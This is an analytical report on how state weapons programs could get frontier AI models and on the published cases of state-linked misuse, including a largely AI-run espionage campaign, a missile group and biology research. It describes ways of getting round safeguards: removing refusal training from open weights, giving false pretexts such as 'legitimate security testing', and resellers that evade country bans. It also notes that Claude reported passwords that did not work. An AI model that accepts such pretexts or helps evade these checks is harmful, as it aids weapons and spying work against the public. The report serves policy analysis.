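# State access to frontier AI models for weapons-relevant work

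## What could a weapons program use an AI model for, and where could it get one?

Governments that develop or maintain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons employ scientists, engineers, programmers and purchasing staff, and an AI model can speed up some of the work of all of them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, come from a handful of companies, most of them American. A government that wants this help often has to get it from someone else, by signing up for a foreign company's service, downloading a published model, turning to a domestic company, or taking a copy without permission. AI companies and their governments have restricted several of these routes, through measures such as customer checks and export controls on chips. The effect of each restriction depends on what other routes the state has.

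A state program is a government weapons program, declared or secret. Weapons-relevant work is any work that serves one, including tasks that would look ordinary in a university or a drug company.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban their members from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling these weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for all its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which work on them openly. A warhead laboratory in one of these five countries can therefore sign a contract with an AI company under its own name, while a biological weapons program in almost any country has to hide its purpose.

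### What a model is, and who controls it

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and the software that runs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, the first phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second phase refines the model for particular uses. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

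Inference means running the trained model to answer a question. A single answer costs little, although recent models use far more computing power per question than older ones did because they work through many intermediate steps. A government that could never afford to train a model may still be able to afford inference if it can get the weights or find someone to run them on its behalf.

A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the company that offers the service, the provider. Users send requests to those servers and receive answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that this arrangement lets the provider update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer, or shut the system down. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer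 can do none of this. Users can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass on copies, and nobody can recall it.

Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open-weight model, Pan and Cheng (2025) pointed out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that when a model runs on local hardware, its developer can no longer detect misuse, enforce guardrails or check what the user wants it for. They were mainly concerned with terrorists, but the point applies at least as well to a government ministry, which is more likely to have the hardware to run such a model.

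Developers try to stop models from helping with dangerous requests by training them to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. These safeguards are imperfect even on hosted models. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced exercise that produced over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their usage rules. Open-weight models can be run without the developer's filters and monitoring, and a skilled user can also undo the refusal training.

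Safeguards can also be separated from the underlying model. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic judged that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Two customers of the same company can therefore have quite different tools built on the same weights, and someone who stole the weights would not be restricted by the safeguards.

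Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, while language models learn mostly from text. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Evo 2 as an example. Evo 2 was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease or propose new genetic sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. Each design tool handles one family of tasks, unlike a language model, which can explain, plan and write code across many subjects. Design tools have also traditionally required users who know what data to enter and how to interpret the results.

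One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 of these tools. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear, because language models can now run other software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such systems and found that they could manage the first steps of operating biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. According to the paper, how well these systems can complete a design task still needs testing.

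### What trained scientists would want from it

Much of the public argument about AI and weapons concerns amateurs, and so do many company policies. Zhang collected the descriptions of dangerous users in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind's describes "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's and Meta's policies extend to well-resourced groups.

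A state program is a research and engineering organisation with staff who already know their subjects, and most of what it might want from a model is the routine work of any such organisation:

- literature review, including old or obscure publications
- software and simulation: writing, repairing and speeding up scientific code
- data analysis
- design: proposing candidates and comparing them
- troubleshooting, when an experiment or a production process fails
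- translation of papers, manuals and correspondence
- procurement: finding equipment and suppliers, and handling the paperwork
- planning of schedules, budgets, staff and logistics

Nearly all the work a weapons program could give an AI model looks like civilian work, and much of the time the two are indistinguishable. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes how the AI models, biological data and manufacturing equipment that drug developers use to find medicines could also reduce the time and expertise needed to make a biological weapon. A request to fix a simulation or summarise forty papers could come from a civilian researcher or a weapons researcher. Defensive research makes the distinction harder, because governments lawfully study dangerous agents to protect against them. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical,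 Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as to enable more sophisticated weapons. A provider trying to tell these cases apart will often learn more from the customer's identity than from their requests.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation funded by a Pentagon agency, surveyed specialists on each type of weapon with about 150 questions. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up many stages of a weapons program, and actors who already have expertise and resources gain the most. These are the opinions of small groups (17 to 53 people on most of the core questions), mostly from the United States and its allies. Direct evidence is scarce because, as Bengio and colleagues note, data on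 state use is often classified, and a realistic experiment could itself break national law or the treaties.

In their survey, Bajema and Zarka see limited use for AI in advanced nuclear states, which optimised their weapon designs long ago, and more in states at an earlier stage. For biological weapons, they see the greatest gains for state programs that want novel agents and for a middle group of scientists who know their field but have never made a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly says that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to make up for what they do not know. Together, these sources suggest that a model is most useful to people who are skilled enough to use its answers but still have gaps in their knowledge. That describes many state programs, though probably not the American or Russian nuclear laboratories.

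The survey is also old by the standards of the technology. Even in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. That result is much more relevant to trained staff than the usual tests with novices are. Zhang records that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. A state program may already employ a few of those experts. If so, a model would help more by letting the same people get more work done than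 by telling them how to do it.

An AI model cannot supply the materials, facilities or testing that a weapons program needs. It cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, as Bajema and Zarka point out, and a simulation does not show that a weapon will work. A model also cannot replace the hands-on skill that people acquire by doing a procedure many times. Past programs give an idea of the scale required. According to CSIS, the American biological program of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein spent about $10 billion on nuclear weapons and failed. According to the Belfer Center paper, the physical bottlenecks in biology still matter but are weakening. A state can overcome them more easily than a terrorist group because it can own and protect laboratories. Physical bottlenecks still limit how fast a state can move, however, and a program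 waiting for enriched uranium would not get a weapon much sooner by using faster software.

Models do poorly where relevant data is scarce, and most weapons data is secret. An established program has its own test records, which could make a model much more useful to it, but it would be very reluctant to send them to a foreign company's servers.

### The routes to a model

The simplest way for a weapons program to get a model is through an account with a foreign hosted service, held either openly or through a front company, a firm that looks independent but buys for a concealed state user. The second is to download open weights. The third is to use a domestic model, which a government can fund, build itself, or obtain from a local company by contract or compulsion.

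The last route is to copy or steal a model. Copying is done by distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger one's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. This can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues give a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model this way, excluding the cost of its original training. But someone has to collect the answers first, and for a hosted model that means being a customer. Stealing the weights yields the whole model and doesn't require an account.

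| Route | Capability | Secrecy | Dependence on another's permission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted service | Frontier, less whatever the safeguards block | Poor: the provider sees every request | High: the provider can refuse or cut off the user at any time | Low to start, rising with heavy use |
| Open-weight model | Some months to about a year behind the frontier | Good on the state's own machines | None after the download | Weights usually free; chips and staff to run them |
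| Domestic model | Anything from frontier to far behind | Good against foreigners, though company staff may know | On local firms, and often on foreign chips | Hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading one; far less to commandeer one |
| Distilled copy | Part of the stronger model's ability | Exposed while collecting answers, good afterwards | Needs access to the original for a time | Small beside full training |
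| Stolen weights | Frontier on the day of the theft, ageing after that | Good in use, if the theft stays hidden | None | An intelligence operation, plus the chips to run a large model |

No route is best in every column. The hosted service offers the most ability for the least money, but it is also the only route on which a foreign company can watch the work as it happens. A program can also combine routes. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to build custom models on their own specialised data, and poorer states to make do with public models and off-the-shelf tools. Open weights reduce that difference, because a program with a small budget can take a model that someone else paid to train and adapt it on its own premises.

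### Three kinds of state

The available routes depend on the state. The United States and China are both recognised nuclear powers with leading AI industries of their own, though Chinese companies are some way behind American ones. Foreign companies' access rules matter little to governments in this position. Their access depends on whether their own companies will do the work, on what terms, and whether the government can compel them to do it.

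For sanctioned states that already have weapons expertise, a model would mostly save time, because they have trained scientists and data from decades of work. Russia and North Korea have nuclear arsenals and the people who built them, and Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, has a large nuclear and missile workforce. These states have no AI company at the frontier, and the leading American services do not accept customers there. They could instead use open-weight models or weaker domestic ones, buy access through front companies, or steal a model.

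The third kind is a small program, perhaps a few dozen scientists, in a country with neither an AI industry nor a weapons complex. It has the most gaps that a model could fill but the least equipment for acting on the answers. If the country is not under sanctions, the scientists can buy a hosted service as any university there would, as long as nobody suspects what they are doing. If discovered, a program this small could hardly survive the inspections and sanctions likely to follow.

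Some countries fit none of these descriptions well. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are generally counted as nuclear-armed, but none faces sanctions like North Korea's. France has nuclear weapons and a respectable AI company that is not at the frontier. Governments like these can usually use a foreign hosted service, and the harder decision is how much of their weapons work to let an American company see.

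## Have states been seen using AI models for weapons-relevant work?

States have used hosted American models for hacking, propaganda and surveillance, and people linked to their arms industries have used them to work on conventional weapons. The evidence on biological weapons is much more ambiguous. No AI company appears to have published a case of a state-linked user working on a nuclear weapon.

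American weapons laboratories openly use commercial models, and the Chinese military openly buys domestic ones. Public knowledge of secret use comes mostly from the providers, who investigate and ban accounts that break their rules and describe some of the cases in threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, though that count includes ordinary scammers.

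A provider often doesn't know who is behind an account. Its investigators look at language, working hours, targets, and overlaps with hacking groups that security researchers have already tied to a government. Sometimes this evidence isn't enough to identify the state involved. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Korean-speaking users tried to develop malware, and their activity overlapped with known attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI said this was consistent with North Korean involvement but could not independently confirm it. Providers also seldom publish how many accounts a group had. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure covers hacking in general.

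### Hacking, propaganda and surveillance

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used its Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. The company judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. Claude then scouted networks, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily verify the attribution.

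The campaign is good evidence that state operators will do secret work on an American company's servers, but weaker evidence that weapons programs would. Hackers expect their victims to find them eventually, and they lose little when a provider closes their accounts. A hidden biological weapons program would lose far more if it were discovered, so its managers might well avoid those servers.

State hackers kept using Claude after Anthropic publicised the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used AI at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and was particularly interested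 in military drone technology. In July 2026, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which worked through hotel Wi-Fi.

Anthropic reports another espionage case in which attribution to a state is less clear, and it names no government sponsor. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company.

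Google has reported similar activity on its Gemini models. CyberScoop, summarising a Google report from February 2026, describes one North Korean group that gathered information on jobs and salaries at defence companies, another that asked for technical help several days a week, and an Iranian group that researched its victims. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that, as of late 2025, Google had seen no state group gain a breakthrough capability this way. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

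In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported on five state-linked groups. Microsoft noted that the North Korean group had used a model to look up experts on North Korea's nuclear program. The group was looking for people to spy on, and Microsoft did not suggest that it was doing nuclear work.

In the propaganda cases, the users often exposed their operations by asking the model for help with routine office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. The users had invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to stay hidden, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Another user, whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a campaign to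 discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also had it edit status reports on a much larger covert effort.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts linked to the Russian Rybar network. Anthropic removed an account in the Central African Republic whose user wrote pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Outside investigators alerted Anthropic to the account and confirmed who was involved.

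The largest gain a government has made so far may be in surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs intelligence office in China used an AI assistant to replace many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

### Missiles, drones and purchasing

Anthropic also published six weapons cases, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. All involve conventional weapons rather than biological, chemical or nuclear ones, but they are still useful evidence because the users wanted help with software, documents and purchasing, as a state program might.

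In the case that went furthest, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three rocket and missile projects, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another reviewing it and another doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

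In one of the Chinese cases, a defence researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Account data and the content of the requests linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. Another user in China wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and had Claude review each draft as a hostile critic. Anthropic thought this person worked with a defence manufacturer but could not identify which one. The third user led a small team that wrote briefings for senior officials on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers.

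A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European goods. The manager's briefings openly described the aim as getting around European trade controls, but Anthropic noted that each request looked mundane by itself. The other Russian case involved software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic judged that the builders were freelancers, not a state body, although they claimed government funding. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

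### Biological research with state links

The same report describes five biological cases, which Anthropic believed were the first any company had made public. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and many scientific details, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They appeared to be civilian researchers, but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator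 returned within days. The platform later sent biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Meanwhile, the research continued, and the researchers still got editorial help from Claude.

Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case, which concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, a user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The project was about how these viruses evade the immune system. The safeguards allowed the request because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

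The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties cover. The researchers described mostly medical goals and worked within state-supported programs. One told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. That researcher may have been hiding a weapons purpose or protecting unpublished work.

In these cases, scientists with state links used an American model for research that could serve a weapon. The cases do not establish that any of the scientists worked for a weapons program, and the scientists themselves might not know if they did. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

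The published cases are also among the more worrying in a much larger body of work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation because it removed the names. Anthropic also has a stake in that interpretation, since it uses the cases to argue that providers should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

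### "Capable of using" and "is using"

The US government has been more willing to name a country, but it has claimed less. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine-learning tools "to advance efforts related to BW [biological weapons] applications".

That sentence is about China's ability, which is unsurprising because any country with competent biologists and an internet connection could download a biological design tool or an open-weight model. A statement that China "is using" AI for this purpose would need evidence of actual use, such as intercepted messages, a source in a laboratory or a published paper describing the work. The Washington Times (2025) reported the ability as use when it wrote that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

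The department states as fact that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin research with potential weapons applications. If the research is happening and AI tools are free, some of the researchers probably use them, but the department did not draw that inference in public.

One of Anthropic's toxin cases comes close to connecting the two claims. Anthropic notes that international compliance assessments of the researcher's location raise concerns about the same class of toxins and about the use of AI for biological weapons. This resembles the department's passage on China. But Anthropic does not name a country, and the project had an explicit medical goal.

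The department asserts that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, and that Iran still intends to do offensive biological weapons research. It does not mention AI in its biological weapons findings on any of the three.

China denies the underlying accusation. It says it complies with the Biological Weapons Convention and has never had an active biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China supports the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction. These are general positions, and China does not seem to have responded to the sentence about AI.

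Congress requires an unclassified compliance report by 15 April each year, with classified annexes as necessary, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. No 2026 edition appears to be public, so the latest wording is from the 2025 edition, which covers events in 2024.

### What the companies cannot see

A provider can watch only its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that state users often work with more than one model. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air defence software also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic saw only the part of the project that went through Claude. If the researcher kept the most sensitive work on the internal model, as a careful person would, no provider could know. Some customers of hosted services also have agreements under which the provider does not retain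 their requests, and the chikungunya platform used such a service.

In 2026, Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude by distillation secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to it. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Another was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. They thought they were using models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Neither was working on a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic learned of them only because their requests were forwarded, which wouldn't happen if a state ran open-weight models on its own machines.

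Governments may know more than they have published. The State Department says more information may exist at a higher classification, and Anthropic shares some of its findings with authorities while withholding details from the public. Published cases also exclude any user who was careful enough to avoid detection.

The lack of nuclear cases is therefore hard to interpret. The threat reports would contain none whether no nuclear program used AI or several ran open-weight models on their own computers. The absence counts somewhat against heavy use of American hosted models for openly nuclear questions, because providers have the best chance of catching those requests. It is very weak evidence about routine programming or purchasing, which would look like civilian work.

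## How do AI companies bar whole countries, and does it work?

AI companies bar a country by leaving it off their list of supported locations and then looking for customers who sign up from there anyway. Finding them is the hard part. Anthropic's list, *Where can I access Claude?*, includes neither Russia nor Yemen, but in the published cases a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau and a missile group in northern Yemen both used Claude. Anthropic has added several kinds of checks over the years, but people in China can still buy Claude at a discount.

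### Who sells to whom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish lists of the countries they support. The versions from April to June 2026 all omit China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and all include India, Pakistan and Israel. The companies differ on some poorer or less stable countries. For example, OpenAI supports Afghanistan, Libya and Myanmar, but Anthropic supports none of them.

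Google's list covers only AI Studio and the Gemini API, two services for developers. Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try Vertex AI, which it sells through its cloud business, so it may still sell services in those countries.

Microsoft is the exception on China. It has the right to sell OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and sets its own policy on who may buy them. Ford and Hawkins report in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* that the TikTok owner ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. In June 2026, ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group also buy models from Microsoft. Microsoft runs the models outside China, in places such as Singapore, because of fears that someone would steal them from a Chinese data centre.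 It uses automated monitoring to catch customers who build competing products, but does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others.

In November 2026, ByteDance was in talks with Microsoft to spend about $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. The chairman of the House committee on China called on Microsoft to stop, and the committee asked it for a briefing, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

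These sales suggest that American sanctions do not require companies to exclude China. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular Chinese organisations, but the United States has no general embargo on the country. OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to sell there, citing theft of their technology and harmful uses.

AI companies have little choice about barring Iran and North Korea, because US law prohibits American companies from exporting almost any service to either country without a licence. The government exempts some communication tools, but those exemptions are meant for ordinary Iranians, not arms laboratories. Russia is under sanctions but not a full embargo. The sanctions cover many named Russian banks, manufacturers and institutes, and in 2024 the United States also banned certain IT services and business software for anyone in the country. Shutting out every Russian student and hobbyist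 therefore goes further than the sanctions clearly require.

| Country | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's developer services | OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Do US sanctions require the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not on the lists | On sale to established companies | No, except for sanctioned organisations |
| Russia | Not on the lists | Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia in 2022 | In part |
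| Iran | Not on the lists | Same sanctions apply | Yes, with some licensed exceptions |
| North Korea | Not on the lists | Same sanctions apply | Yes |

### The checks, in the order they came

AI companies first barred countries by blocking users based on location. A provider can estimate a user's country from their internet address and refuse the connection, which stops users who don't hide where they are. Enforcement was loose for a while, and Chinese companies built applications on OpenAI's models through its API, the channel that lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024, OpenAI announced "additional steps" to block this traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. Microsoft kept selling access to OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, but that October it stopped selling to individuals in mainland China because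 of local regulation, as Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

Companies use phone and payment checks to catch people who have disguised their location. Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported country (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*), and OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country (*ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). Phone numbers and bank cards take money and effort to get, so these checks also make it harder to open thousands of accounts.

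None of this affected a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which would have a real local office, phone line and bank account. Anthropic closed that gap in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. Its terms now exclude organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that countries such as China can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that a subsidiary's work could end up with the military. The rule also covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned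 entities* called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

The ownership rule works best on companies that are open about who owns them. If a firm hides its owners, Anthropic has to identify them itself before it can apply the rule.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. The check is meant to tie an account to a real person, which a phone number may not do. *Identity verification on Claude* says the check applies to "a few use cases", and that users may encounter it when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks for abuse. Anyone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A privacy policy that took effect in July formalised the checks for consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With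 Government ID*. Even a perfect identity check would not show whether a user is working for someone else.

### China's resale market

In May 2026, after all four kinds of check were in place, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) described a busy trade in access to American models. Resellers advertise openly on shopping and software sites, take payment in Chinese currency, and pass customers' requests on to the provider from abroad. Chinese rules make unregistered AI services illegal, but the government mostly leaves small sellers alone, and Qian sees little sign that it wants to cut Chinese developers off.

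Most of the buyers are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model for ordinary reasons. Some businesses run internal work through resellers, and others build resold access into their own products. Smaller resellers buy wholesale and sell to individuals. Some buyers are AI companies collecting answers for distillation. An April 2026 White House memo described Chinese campaigns that used "tens of thousands" of accounts for this purpose, but Qian thinks Washington mistook a general market for one that a few laboratories had set up for themselves.

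Resold access usually costs 70 to 90% less than the official price, typically one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Resellers get some of their access below the official price, and some deliver a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Some may also sell records of their customers' requests, though Qian could not verify this.

Banning an account does little to this trade because few sellers depend on any one account. According to Qian, mostly separate businesses supply the accounts, run the resale services and sell to the public. A ban removes one account or, at worst, puts one reseller out of business. The suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours. The reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case was back within days. Each new check also creates business for people who can get around it. Identity checks have created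 demand for other people's identities, and Qian warns that those people, often poor and far from China, may later find their details used for fraud.

Qian's study relies partly on informal conversations and public discussions among developers, and it doesn't estimate how many people use resellers or how much they spend. The best numbers on use come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German information security centre. Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects whose published code called a commercial language model, and 21 of these used at least one reseller. By tracing the resellers' addresses through other published code, they identified 17 services that appeared in 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where access is restricted. Reseller use is presumably at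 least as common among scientists who don't publish their code.

### What the buyer actually gets

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether resold models were what the sellers claimed. They chose three of the 17 services, bought access to eight models from each, and compared the 24 combinations with the official versions. The tests ran from September to December 2025.

The largest gap was on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers, with all three resellers scoring about equally low. The same model's score also dropped by more than 40 percentage points on a legal test.

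The tests do not show that resellers swapped the model behind the medical result, which Qian cites as evidence of swapping. The researchers checked each model's identity by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. This method was right 96% of the time in a trial where they already knew the models' identities. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers provided the real model but turned off or reduced its step-by-step reasoning to save money.

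There was evidence of swapping elsewhere. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the identity test. One seller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese open-weight model. Two sellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, another small Chinese model. The second finding is a bit puzzling, because these two sellers' models scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse.

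A swapped model can be hard to notice. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself on difficult science questions, it scored 42.93%, against 44.61% for GPT-4o mini, the model it seemed to have replaced. On competition mathematics it scored 3.33%, against 14.44%. A buyer who tested the service with science questions might have been satisfied, then received bad answers on problems that needed long chains of reasoning. Price had no detectable relation to quality across the 24 combinations.

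This matters a lot to anyone who needs reliable technical answers. A laboratory might test a model carefully, find that it is good at diagnosing failed experiments, and start to rely on it. If the reseller then switches to a cheaper model, those tests no longer apply, and the new answers may look just as confident. Programmers would catch many of the errors when their code failed to run, but a bad explanation of a failed experiment could waste weeks of laboratory work before anyone suspected the model. Experienced scientists would spot more of the mistakes, but checking the answers would take up time the model was supposed to save.

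Resellers do not reliably offer a less restricted model. In tests with harmful requests, some resold models gave more harmful answers than the official models, and others less harmful ones.

The audit covered only three services, and most of the models it tested are now well out of date. One of the three also did much better than the others in mathematics and science, averaging only 2.64 points below the official scores. Some resold access is clearly real, since Anthropic could read the virologists' requests in the chikungunya case only because they reached Claude. So a program that bought from a reseller might get a frontier model, a weakened one or something else, and it would have trouble telling which. The service might also shut down. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing, and 15 of the 17 were run by individuals whose identity customers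 could not verify.

### Are the bans worth having?

The bans have not raised the price of access in China, where resold Claude is cheaper than the official version in the United States. Supporters can still argue that the bans make access harder and limit its scale. Buyers face unreliable answers, services that close without notice, and unknown intermediaries who can read every request. Large companies have the most to lose from these problems, which may be part of why ByteDance buys from Microsoft.

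Nobody seems to have measured how much Chinese use the bans prevent. ByteDance's spending gives a rough idea of how much one company will buy when it can do so openly. Resellers probably couldn't supply nearly that much to one customer without the provider noticing, so the bans probably keep Chinese companies from building large products on Claude.

But a weapons program may not need nearly that scale. A few dozen scientists who want help with papers, code and grant applications could manage with a small number of accounts, and the chikungunya reseller served a group of about that size. A limit on volume would matter more to a program that wanted to run many copies of a model around the clock. For a small team doing routine work, the bans are mostly an inconvenience.

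Critics of the bans, including Qian, argue that they destroy providers' ability to trace users. When a customer goes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's address and account instead of the customer's. It cannot easily tell which requests come from the same person, and if it bans the account, it punishes the reseller while the user switches to another. The bans also push millions of potential ordinary customers towards the same resellers that a weapons scientist might use, which makes the scientist harder to spot.

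This argument is good but easy to overstate. A secret program would not sign up under its own name even if its country were allowed, so a ban loses the provider little direct information about it. Many customers would also stay with resellers for the discount if the bans were lifted. And providers can still learn a good deal from the requests themselves. Anthropic worked out what kind of scientists the chikungunya reseller was serving without having sold any of them an account.

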